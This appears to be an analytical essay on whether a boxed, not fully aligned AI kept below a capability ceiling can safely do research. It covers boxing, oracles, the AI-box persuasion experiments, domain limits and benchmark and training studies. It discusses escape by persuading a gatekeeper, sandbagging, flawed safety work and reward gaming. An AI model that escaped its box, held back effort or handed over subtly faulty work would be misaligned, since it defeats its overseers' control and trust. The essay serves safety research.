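# Getting useful work from a confined AI that is not fully aligned: the capability ceiling argument and its limits

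## The argument and its terms

The capability ceiling argument is a proposal in AI safety for getting valuable work from an AI system when its developers cannot be sure of its aims. Its proponents consider a system that is slightly better than people at some kind of research and runs in a restricted environment. They hold that, below a certain level of ability, such a system could not seize control of the world from inside that environment even if it tried. Developers could then use it before anyone has solved the harder problem of giving an AI exactly the aims its developers intend. The most ambitious use is safety research, where a system too weak to be dangerous would help people make stronger systems safe.

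Holden Karnofsky gives a version of the argument under the heading "limited AI" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He suggests that a restricted system might do large amounts of safety research, build convincing demonstrations of the risks, or patch the security holes that a dangerous AI would otherwise exploit. He is hopeful about this approach but not confident in it. The same system could also do research on making AI bigger and more capable, and he expects unrestricted systems to be more powerful in the end. The plan therefore works only if developers stay with limited systems until they can make the stronger ones safe.

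### Aims, takeover and the reason to expect trouble

In Cold Takes' usage, an AI has aims if it makes calculations and plans towards particular states of the world, as a chess program aims for checkmate. It need not have feelings or wishes. An AI is *aligned* if its aims match the ones its developers intend, and *not fully aligned* if they differ or may differ, even if it never acts on the difference.

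In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) presents several definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define it as having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while Joe Carlsmith defines it as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. Thorstad points out that, on a definition by goals, a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The term therefore covers everything from a harmless quirk to settled hostility, and developers who say that their system is "not fully aligned" may not know where in that range it lies.

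Training can produce misaligned aims in two ways. First, developers may reward a proxy for what they care about. In one of Thorstad's examples, a system was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the red brick's height and learned to turn that brick on its end. Second, a system may learn a goal that fits its training but misfires elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. These systems are very simple, and Thorstad doubts that the examples carry over to models trained on most of what people have written. He accepts, though, that today's models remain hard to interpret, which means developers cannot simply inspect a model to learn its aims.

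*Takeover* means an AI gaining power that people can no longer take back. Karnofsky describes it as an outcome in which AIs, not humans, determine what happens in the world, whether they kill people or merely contain them. He sketches two ways this could happen. A single system might have abilities far enough beyond any person's to break into software across the world or design new weapons. Or each system might be about as capable as a human, but people might deploy so many, with access to so much, that the systems outnumber or out-resource humans.

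*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power and resources, because these help with most goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists the subgoals usually proposed: improving oneself, preserving oneself and one's goals, and acquiring resources. The thesis gives a reason to worry even about a system built to prove theorems, because more computing power would help it do so and being switched off would stop it.

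Thorstad separates the thesis into three claims, each harder to show than the last. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power. This is harder to show because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The third claim, which the case for alarm requires, is that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking strong enough to establish it. The separation seems right to methodical sceptics and believers alike, but one piece of his evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it declined with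 sensible moral reasons. But as he himself writes of systems with hidden aims, a system that meant to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them.

Proponents of a capability ceiling do not have to settle that dispute. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, bases the case for alarm on six premises, which Thorstad restates: (1) powerful systems that plan and act will become feasible; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans; (5) this will scale up to the disempowerment of all humans; and (6) that will be a catastrophe. Thorstad challenges the reasoning behind difficult alignment and power-seeking. A believer in the ceiling can grant both and still deny that the systems will get the power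 they seek. The ceiling matters more if Thorstad is wrong, because safety then depends on it.

### Boxes, oracles and two kinds of control

A *box* is an environment that limits what an AI can observe, do and send out. The best-known early dispute about boxes is an imagined exchange that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published in 2002. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a far more intelligent one would make its keepers want to let it out. Most readers remember the claim about the more intelligent AI, but the claim that a box might hold a less intelligent one is an early form of the capability ceiling argument.

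Yudkowsky then staged the dispute as a role-play in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They talked over a private chat channel for at least two hours, and he promised the gatekeeper a small sum for holding out, $10 for Nathan Russell in March 2002 and $20 for David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky (2002) reported both runs to a mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments* and pointed to a protocol he had drawn up for later ones. The AI player may not offer real money or favours, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the releasing words does not count as a release. The gatekeeper must keep talking, alone can release the AI, and loses only by really deciding to do so. Neither player may reveal what was said. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky won both 2002 runs and lost two of three later ones.

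Yudkowsky calls the results strictly anecdotal, which is fair, since there were five runs and no public transcripts, and his stated policy was to play only against advocates of boxing who could not imagine being persuaded. Still, a human played the AI every time. If the reports are accurate, an AI needs no more than a persuasive human's skill to get out when the only safeguard is one person's refusal to release it. That bears more directly on the ceiling than on superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), which was Yudkowsky's concern. Getting out is not yet takeover, and a committee of gatekeepers, one of the untried variants Yudkowsky lists, might have held out better.

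An *oracle* is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom, and the fullest early treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). It examines physical security, the risk that an oracle would manipulate its questioners, and which questions are safe to ask, and concludes that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. The paper considers how to confine a potentially superintelligent oracle that might be strong enough to take over, whereas the ceiling argument concerns a system that is not strong enough to do so.

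Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the vocabulary that most later authors use. He divides the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two classes, which EA Forum's *Capability control method* puts in a line: capability control restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection restricts what it wants to do. As IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises the chapter, capability control has four forms:

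- boxing, which confines the system;
- incentive methods, which place it where good behaviour serves its own goals;
- stunting, which holds down its abilities or the information it gets;
- tripwires, which test for signs of danger and shut the system down if they find any.

A capability ceiling combines stunting with a box. Bostrom thought that any method of capability control or motivation selection had to be in place before an AI reached superintelligence, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards. He recommended using capability control to supplement motivation selection, not replace it. The argument examined here relies more heavily on capability control, because for a limited time and purpose, control over what the system can do has to make up for the failure to get its motives right.

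### The argument in five premises

Two thresholds carry the argument. The *usefulness threshold*, U, is the least ability with which a system can do a given piece of work. The *danger threshold*, D, is the least ability with which a system could take over from a given box in a given world. A *capability ceiling* is a limit on ability that developers set below D, and the *window* is the range of ability above U and below D. The argument then runs:

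1. The work needs ability U.
2. Takeover from this box needs ability D.
3. U is below D.
4. Developers can build a system whose ability lies between U and D, and can keep it there for as long as the work takes.
5. Such a system will do the work, although it is not fully aligned.

Therefore people can get the work done, by a system that is not fully aligned, without risking takeover by that system.

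The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 depends on how hard the work is, and premise 3 on whether a system able to do it would already be dangerous. Both fall under the question "Does useful work require a dangerous system?", on which researchers disagree most sharply when the work is alignment research. Premise 3 is easier to defend if a system can be very capable in one field and weak elsewhere, so it also depends on "Can strong ability be limited to one domain?" and on the results of "Experiments that withhold or remove knowledge". Premises 2 and 4 belong to "Does the box hold, and can the ceiling be measured?". A developer who cannot locate D, or cannot tell how capable the system is, cannot know whether it is in the window.

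Commercial incentives also bear on premise 4. Everitt and colleagues report that Bostrom and the writer Gwern both worry about the incentive to give specialised AIs general abilities. The more tasks people hand to an AI, the more it can help them, so this incentive may be too strong to resist, particularly where several organisations compete. Even if the window exists, organisations might not stay inside it.

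Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but the first four establish only that the system is able to do the task and unable to take over. A system with other aims might hold back its best effort or hand over work with a flaw that its users do not notice. Safety research is an awkward case. If a boxed system produces a plausible but faulty method for aligning its successor, and people rely on it, a stronger, misaligned system could take over while the weak one is still in its box. It is cleaner to treat this as a failure of premise 5 than to count it as a takeover by the weak system and set D lower, since a sound check on the answers would have prevented it. "Answers that a machine can check" covers the favourable case for premise 5, and "Work that only people can judge" covers the unfavourable one.

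The conclusion is also narrower than the word "safe" suggests. It rules out a takeover by the confined system, but not smaller harms such as bad advice, a leaked secret, or damage to the computers the system runs on. Nor does it rule out a takeover by an AI that another developer builds in the meantime.

### Three grounds for calling a boxed system safe

People who call a boxed AI safe may mean that it cannot take over, that it has nothing to gain by trying, or that no harmful answer can get out. Suppose a laboratory keeps an oracle for mathematics. One researcher might trust it because it lacks the knowledge of people and computers needed to plan an escape. Another might trust it because it is designed to maximize only its score on the current problem, which power outside the box would not improve. A third might distrust the oracle and rely instead on a proof checker that discards everything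 except valid proofs.

Only the first researcher relies on a capability ceiling. Her argument has the advantage of assuming nothing about the oracle's motives, but it fails once the oracle's ability exceeds D. Her colleague's argument could in principle hold at any level of ability, but only if the design has produced the intended motive. Producing that motive is itself a form of alignment, though a smaller task than aligning the system with human values in general. The section "Designs that give the system nothing to gain outside the box" discusses this approach. The proof checker works whatever the oracle's goals, but it is useless for work that no program can check, and it protects nobody if the oracle can affect the world other than through its answers.

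Discussions often conflate these. Karnofsky's list of limited systems includes some described by their abilities and others by their motives. "Narrow" systems might help with alignment research without understanding human psychology well enough to deceive anyone, which is a claim about ability. The "myopic" and "unambitious" systems are described by their motives. A *myopic system* cares only about reward within the current short episode, so it has no reason to behave well today in the hope of gaining power next year. An unambitious system has unintended aims that it can satisfy fairly easily. A laboratory may well want all of these protections, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a thousand valid proofs show that the checker is working, but not how close the oracle is to D.

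### Why the danger threshold moves

D is defined relative to a box and a world, so a change in either can move D even if the model stays the same. A laboratory's certification that a model is below the threshold may therefore no longer hold after such a change.

The AI box is the clearest example. A system that can only answer yes or no to a panel of sceptical reviewers needs far more ability to escape than one that chats freely with a single tired engineer, and more than one with an internet connection. Yudkowsky's protocol has one gatekeeper, who alone decides whether to release the AI. If either condition changed, the same persuasive skill might no longer be enough.

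The number of copies and their speed matter too. A thousand copies of a system can divide the labour and attempt tasks that one copy cannot. Speed has much the same effect because it gives the system more time to think between human inspections. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, or more than a millennium of mental work in a day. That is an outer bound, not a forecast, but even a factor of a hundred would give a system more than a month of thinking overnight if its overseers let it run. A developer who tests one copy at ordinary speed and then deploys ten thousand fast ones has measured against the wrong D.

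The threshold, D, also depends on conditions outside the box. It falls if people give AI systems control over money, factories and laboratories, because an escaped system then has more to work with, but it rises if people find and repair the weaknesses such a system would exploit. Karnofsky proposes using AI for these repairs. Developers would train several systems rewarded only for exposing vulnerabilities, and each would have to find some that the others missed, so a system would seldom gain by keeping one back for later. An attractive feature of the plan is that a first generation of boxed systems could raise the threshold for the next.

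U also moves, often in the same direction as D. A chemist without a laboratory has to be cleverer than one with a laboratory to reach the same result, and a boxed AI without search engines or instruments likewise has to be more capable. Tightening the box therefore raises both the ability needed for takeover and the ability needed for the work. Running more copies lowers both. Karnofsky notes that a team of limited AIs could be much more powerful than any member and, depending on the details, more dangerous. The argument depends on the gap between the two thresholds, so a measure that raises D by ten points and U by fifteen makes matters worse.

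### A worked example with two skills

The argument so far has treated ability as a single quantity, much as Everitt and colleagues do when they adopt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But real work and real takeovers depend on particular skills. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, explains a threshold from Bostrom's book that applies to sets of skills. A set meets the threshold if it would let a patient, internally united agent with no opponents take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold appears to be low, since human intelligence would meet it, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. An agent in a box does have opponents, so its threshold is higher. Meeting it still takes a combination of skills, and a system may be far above people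 in one of them without meeting it.

The following example uses two skills, and all its numbers are invented. The work requires a research skill of 70, while taking over from inside the box requires a strategic skill of 80. Strategic skill covers planning against opponents, deceiving them and acquiring resources.

If the two skills are independent, developers can raise research skill without limit and stay within the window. A system at 90 in research and 40 in strategy exceeds the 70 in research that the work requires, but falls short of the 80 in strategy that takeover requires.

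Now suppose that strategic skill is always research skill minus 5, because the same training produces both. Strategic skill reaches 80 when research skill reaches 85, so the window runs only from 70 to 85. More generally, if strategic skill trails research skill by *k* points, the system becomes dangerous at a research skill of 80 + *k*, and the window is 10 + *k* points wide. If strategic skill is instead 10 points ahead of research skill (*k* = −10), the window closes, because a system becomes able to take over as soon as it becomes useful.

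| How the skills are related | Strategic skill needed for takeover | Research skill at which the system is useful and cannot take over |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, strategy held at 40 | 80 | 70 and above |
| Strategy = research − 5 | 80 | From 70 to just under 85 |
| Strategy = research − 5, looser box | 70 | From 70 to just under 75 |
| Strategy = research + 10 | 80 | None |

The third row keeps the second row's model and changes only the box. Letting the system browse the internet, for example, lowers the strategic skill needed for takeover from 80 to 70, which shrinks the window from 15 points to 5. (For simplicity, the row leaves the research skill needed for the work at 70, though better access would probably lower that too.) Measurement error narrows the window further. A developer who can measure research skill only to within 5 points needs a reading between 75 and 80 to be sure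 the system is inside the second row's window, and no reading could ensure this for the third row.

Developers could put off finding out exactly where the danger begins if the skills are independent, because progress at the work would bring them no closer to it. But if the skills are linked, every improvement at the work reduces the safety margin. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether training that makes a system better at research also makes it better at strategy.

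## Can strong ability be limited to one domain?

A *domain limit* restricts strong ability or knowledge to one field, such as mathematics. In the worked example above, a domain limit would hold strategic skill at 40 while research skill rises past 70. Chess engines show that such limits can exist. An engine that beats every grandmaster is no nearer to taking over the world than one that loses to beginners, because it can only choose chess moves. It is much less clear whether anyone could build a research system with such a limit.

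### What it means for takeover to be inconceivable

Proponents of domain limits sometimes say that takeover is not even conceivable to a narrow system. They may mean any of these:

- **Missing concepts.** The system has no representation of people, of the computer it runs on, or of itself as something that people could switch off. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has nothing with which to plan against its operators.
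- **Missing skills.** The system has the concepts but cannot use them well enough. A language model may have read a thousand accounts of coups and still be a hopeless plotter.
- **A bounded task.** The system has the knowledge and perhaps the skill, but its work never leads it to consider takeover. A translation system could know a lot about politics and use it only to choose the right word for "minister".

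Missing concepts and missing skills both limit ability, so they can hold a system below the danger threshold, D. A bounded task limits only what the system does with its ability, so the protection may disappear when somebody assigns a different task. Developers can test for skills, at least roughly, but to establish that a concept is missing, they would have to inspect the model's internals or control everything it learned from. Even then, a system good at science might infer that somebody was setting its problems.

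A chess engine is an excellent example of a safe system, but it has all three protections at once, so it is hard to tell from this example which of them makes it safe.

### Proposals for narrow systems

Specialised systems are already better than any human at chess, Go, poker and drone racing. Aguirre (2025) gives these examples in *Keep the Future Human* and argues that people should build more such tools but stop short of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He thinks people can govern the risks of systems that are highly capable but narrow, or general but dependent on constant human oversight. He wants governments to cap the computation that goes into AI and impose strict liability on developers who combine all three properties.

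In the ceiling argument's terms, Aguirre claims that a system does not reach D unless it is high in autonomy, generality and intelligence. If so, developers could stay below D by limiting any one of these, and could choose the least burdensome limit. But autonomy depends partly on deployment. A company can take a general and intelligent model that answers one question at a time and wrap it in a program that lets it work unattended for days. Aguirre observes that the major companies are putting vast resources into autonomy. A limit on generality, fixed in training, would be harder for a later user to undo.

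In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) relies on limiting each system's task rather than its knowledge. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each developed for a task, which together could do everything a general agent could do. One of those services would develop new ones. His main example is translation, which broad knowledge of the world improves. He holds that a system can have such knowledge at a superintelligent level and still do nothing but translate. He also says engineering design divides into subtasks, none of which needs an agent with plans of its own. He argues that strong optimization can even help, since a system optimized hard for one task has little room for anything else.

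That last point is persuasive for translation, where developers can compare millions of outputs with good examples, but weaker for tasks whose requirements nobody can state in advance. Drexler also accepts that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could empower people with bad intentions. He calls for more study of when a system of services would begin to behave like an agent. The danger threshold applies to the services combined, as it does to Karnofsky's teams of limited AIs.

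In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal to limit a model by keeping certain concepts out of it. Developers would train the model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to make sure it was not thinking about anything else. The model would learn nothing about human psychology, so it would be much less able to deceive anyone. Hubinger did not think the restricted training was enough by itself. The best possible problem-solver of this kind might still benefit from power and resources, and a model that thought only about its assigned problems might solve them by building another model that thought about other things too. He therefore wanted a further safeguard, such as ruling out learned optimization inside the model or making sure that any such optimization was myopic.

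The year before, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* had made a broader case for such ignorance, giving reasons for caution about any design in which the AI learns a model of human preferences, thought or behaviour. Much safety research relies on such designs, because human values are hard to write down and an AI might learn them by watching people. One of the main attractions of avoiding them is that a system that has never learned much about people is unlikely to manipulate them, for example by tricking them into launching nuclear weapons. The main objection is that human oversight teaches the system about its overseers. Developers who correct a model's reasoning give it evidence about what people notice and approve of, so they may have to choose between keeping a system ignorant of people and supervising it closely.

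Another approach would limit what the system affects without limiting what it knows. *Domain-limited optimization* sets out a hypothesis from Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents. Suppose a long list of variables describes the state of the world. An optimizer is a system that pushes the world towards some set of states, and it may push extremely hard on a few of those variables while leaving the rest alone. Dovetail compares this with the electricity in a power line, which could do terrible damage if it went elsewhere. Engineers understand the physics well enough to know that it will stay in the wire.

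The analogy states the goal well, but nobody has a comparable theory of which variables a trained neural network will affect. Even a theorem prover changes more than the list of proven theorems, since it uses memory and electricity and somebody reads its output. Dovetail hypothesizes that such optimizers can be built safely and speculates that systems theory might supply the definitions. It also notes that some systems may be domain-limited only for a time, like a ball resting in a shallow dip, and that this temporary stability is poorly understood.

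### Why a general system may not divide

Yudkowsky raised the classic objection to domain limits in *Limited AGI*, a wiki page last updated in 2017. He agrees that an AI built for a limited task could be safer, since it may need only limited powers. But he argues that strong ability in a particular field often comes from a general architecture. Such a system isn't built with separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so developers can't build the two at different strengths. Proposals to remove the system's "drive" or "emotion" have the same problem, because they assume that ambition is a separate part. To know which limits are easy to impose, developers would need to understand the system's internal processes well enough to see where they naturally divide.

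Yudkowsky adds that gaining ability is instrumentally convergent, so pressure to exceed a limit would arise in many places at once, and developers would have to counter it in all of them. He would rather have a system that never searches for ways around its limits than one that searches while a filter blocks what it finds. In effect, he is asking for a bounded task whose bounds are built into the system's reasoning as well as its instructions.

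His objection is strongest against missing skills. If one general process produces both mathematics and strategy, weakening that process to limit strategy will also weaken mathematics. The objection is weaker against missing concepts, since a brilliant general reasoner who had never heard of cars could not drive one, at least until she had a chance to learn.

A related argument is based on what the work requires rather than on the system's architecture. Difficult, open-ended research requires planning. The researcher has to predict the results of different actions, choose among them, and notice and get around obstacles. Those abilities do not depend on the goal. One critic of science-only training compares this to driving, since somebody who can drive a red car can drive a blue one. If science and takeover both consist largely of getting around obstacles, a system good enough at one has most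 of the abilities it needs for the other.

Participants in a 2022 online discussion of "pervasive consequentialism" debated whether strong ability can be limited to one domain. (*Consequentialism* here means choosing actions by their predicted results, not the moral theory.) One participant pointed out that a chess program is limited to chess only because its developers can describe the whole space of moves and give it nothing else. A person told to win at chess by any means would download a chess engine rather than study openings. An AI told to produce a great scientific hypothesis might likewise find it easier to acquire money and computers first than to work on the problem directly with what it had.

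Another participant replied that the relevant question is how agentic the *first* system able to do the task will be. He granted that a highly capable agent may well do undesirable things whatever its task. But humans came to dominate the Earth without having solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, because evolution directed human intelligence much more towards building societies than towards mathematics. Training might direct an AI the other way. He expected an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be comparatively bad at taking over the world, though not narrow by present standards.

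A third participant questioned the analogy, suggesting that people may have failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis first because hardly any of them were trying. A fairer test would compare an imaginary history in which solving it was humanity's main goal with one in which world domination was. This objection seems right, and it weakens the example, but it doesn't settle the matter because nobody knows how the two histories would compare.

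In one example from the discussion, a special-purpose algorithm might build a billion-dollar company by trading shares extremely well. If the company must also make a product in an established, competitive industry, the system has to model rivals who respond to its plans, and it could then easily come to model its owners as rivals too. The two tasks may be similarly difficult when measured in dollars, but only the second requires strategy. In this respect, much of mathematics looks more like trading shares, while running a research programme, with its funders, colleagues and competitors, looks more like running the company.

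Both sides allowed for a capability ceiling. One participant noted that a system might realise that betraying people would serve its goals and still be too weak to succeed. The defender of science systems conceded that his argument stops working at some point. A system with enough general ability could take over easily even if takeover were its weakest subject, so a comparative weakness is protective only while the system is also weak in absolute terms.

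### How strongly abilities go together

If a general system really has no separate modules, its scores on different tests should rise and fall together from one model to the next. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two opposing statistical models of test scores. In simplified form, the first gives each benchmark (a standard test set) its own ability:

score of model *i* on benchmark *k* = *λ*ₖ × *f*ᵢₖ + error, with no correlation between the abilities *f* for different benchmarks.

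The second gives each model *i* a single general ability, *g*ᵢ:

score of model *i* on benchmark *k* = *λ*ₖ × *g*ᵢ + error.

The *loading*, *λ*, measures how much a test depends on the ability. The first model would be the best case for limiting ability to one domain, and the second would be the worst. Real data can lie between them. Researchers often report the share of all variation in scores that one common factor can explain.

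That share is large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. If all the tests depended equally on this factor, any two would correlate at 0.75. A model two standard deviations above average in mathematics would then be expected to score 1.5 standard deviations above average in any other tested skill. If scores also followed a bell curve, only about one such model in 85 would be below average in that other skill.

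Abilities may be even more closely linked within a field. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) finds that one component explains 95% of the variation in the scores of 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Ten models is a very small sample, but the result offers no support for the idea that limiting a model's skill could prevent some kinds of security work while permitting others.

Other analyses find several partly separate abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that identified separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling across 34 tasks from HELM, a large test suite. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the abilities were distinct but far from independent. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides scores into eight latent skills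 and finds that some tasks people would group together, such as sorting texts into given classes and clustering them by similarity, depend on different skills.

The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one component explains 90% of the variation. On four of the tests, that share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers mostly improved models by making them larger, and 64% for models released from September 2024, when training for long step-by-step reasoning became common. The 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the apparent split cannot be confirmed statistically.

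He also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. This result appears to support domain limits more than any other in these studies, but it doesn't show that the two skills are separate. The knowledge test is recent, so only later models have taken it, and most of those already do well on the older coding test. When scores bunch near the top, the correlation will be low whether or not the skills are linked.

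There are two more reasons not to infer D from a correlation. First, Krakauer notes that models are not independent individuals like the people in a psychological study. Each generation improves on the last, so newer models do better than older ones at everything. Developers also train almost all of them on similar text and want them to do well on every test. The correlations therefore describe what happens when nobody tries to build a narrow system, not what would happen if somebody did. Second, these tests do not measure the strategic skill that takeover needs. A model's score on school mathematics or multiple-choice science questions is only weak evidence of whether it could deceive a team of people for months.

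### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Training experiments address this question more directly, because researchers can teach a model one subject and see how its ability in others changes. Most recent experiments use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The usual alternative is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

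In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used both methods to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model on mathematics problems alone. RL raised its score on a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6%, on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%, and on ACPBench, a test of planning, from 10.7% to 65.4%. Imitation produced narrower gains. It also raised the science and planning scores, but it lowered the coding score to 21.9% and the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%.

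The reported planning gain is probably much too large, so the result is less worrying than it looks for anyone who wants an AI that can do mathematics but cannot plan. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same base model before training and found that it scored 54.3% on ACPBench, not 10.7%. After RL on mathematics it scored 66.1%, almost the same as the trained model in the earlier study. The gain was therefore 12 points in this study and 55 in the earlier one, mostly because the two test procedures gave the base model such different scores. Base models often fail to give an answer in the form a test requires, even when they can solve the problem.

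Cheng and colleagues also gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The two models often moved in opposite directions:

| Skill tested | Qwen, before and after (%) | Gemma, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
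| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

A developer could not have predicted from the Qwen results whether training on mathematics would make Gemma better or worse at planning. Training only on mathematics also made both models slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests, as the last row shows. The narrow training still produced general models, with a different mix of strengths and somewhat weaker safeguards.

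To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues model a solution in two stages: the AI selects a strategy and then carries it out. RL favours strategies that worked on the training problems, and the preference carries over to new problems that the model represents in a similar way. In an idealised limit, the chance of picking a valid strategy for a new problem becomes

*P*(favoured and valid) ÷ *P*(favoured),

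where both probabilities are those of the model before training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a problem into cases 50% of the time, works backwards from the goal 30% of the time and reasons by analogy 20% of the time. Training on mathematics favours the first two. On a planning problem that only working backwards can solve, the chance of a valid strategy rises from 30% to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%. If only analogy works, it falls from 20% to zero.

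On this account, learning mathematics makes a system better at strategy to the extent that outwitting people takes the same methods as proving theorems. Some parts of outwitting people surely do, such as working backwards from a goal, but reading a colleague's mood does not. The account also implies that RL on one subject mostly rearranges abilities the model already had. Of 3,840 answers compared, 12.7% used an approach absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question, though more attempts might have produced some of those approaches.

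A system that seems to lack a skill when given one attempt may succeed when given many. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, untrained Qwen succeeded 3.8% of the time on a single try, but solved 34% of the puzzles at least once in 1,024 tries. Training on mathematics raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%. The earlier warning about testing one copy and deploying thousands therefore also applies to skills outside a system's field, at least on tasks where the system can tell which attempt worked.

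*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence for domain limits. It compared 18 RL-trained models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87% in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.19% elsewhere. One coding model gained 30% in its own field and lost 23% outside it. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different field. The fields were mathematics, code, and subjects that depend on knowledge, such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics improved performance in code, and the reverse, but neither improved performance in the knowledge subjects. Training on the knowledge subjects did improve performance in mathematics and code.

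The same asymmetry appears in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which covers six fields. Mathematics, code and science gained from training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved mainly through training in their own. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports much the same for a smaller Qwen model. Training in any of four fields improved its mathematics, but its logic and puzzle skills hardly changed with training in other fields. Not all results fit this pattern. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised puzzle scores from 9.07% to 24.08% and made coding worse. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%.

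One explanation for the asymmetry is that a model already learns a lot of mathematics, code and science from its original training text, and practice at almost any kind of reasoning helps the model use this knowledge. This would be a problem if it extended to strategy, because the same text contains a lot about negotiation, fraud and war. But practice at mathematics did not improve performance in law and medicine, which the text also covers thoroughly. This suggests that the effect may not extend to strategy.

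All of these experiments start with general language models, most of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems. These models have already learned about people, computers and AI from their original training, so the experiments test whether extra skill in mathematics carries over to other domains. They don't test whether a model that learned *only* mathematics would ever become strategic, which is the test Hubinger's proposal needs. Work on filtering training data comes closer to that test, and "Experiments that withhold or remove knowledge" covers it.

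The results count against both of the simple rows in the two-skill worked example. Research and strategy are unlikely to be fully independent in a general language model, since training on mathematics often changes planning ability. The two skills also do not stay a fixed 5 points apart, because the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model. A developer could not infer strategic skill from progress in research and would have to measure it again after every round of training.

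### Work that a narrow system could do

A truly narrow system suits problems that its input can describe completely. In protein structure prediction, the standard example, the system receives a sequence of amino acids and returns a shape. It needs no information about diseases or the people who want to cure them. Searching for a proof of a given theorem in a formal language, laying out a circuit to a fixed specification, and screening a list of compounds for one chemical property all have the same form. Developers can train such systems on known examples or against an automatic score, and can leave information about people out of the training data with little loss of performance.

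Hubinger thought that using narrow systems on problems in pure science and engineering, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, could bring large economic benefits and help cure major illnesses. But if these systems speed up technology without improving anyone's understanding of alignment, they could make a powerful general AI easier to build and no easier to make safe.

Translation, customer service and medical advice can be bounded tasks, but a system that knows nothing about people cannot do them well. For these tasks, a developer has to give up Hubinger's kind of limit and rely on Drexler's. Open-ended research is harder to classify. Solving a stated equation is narrow, but research also requires broader work, such as deciding which equation is worth solving, reading other researchers' work on it and persuading a laboratory to run the experiment. A system that did all of this would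 need most of the concepts that the domain limit was supposed to exclude.

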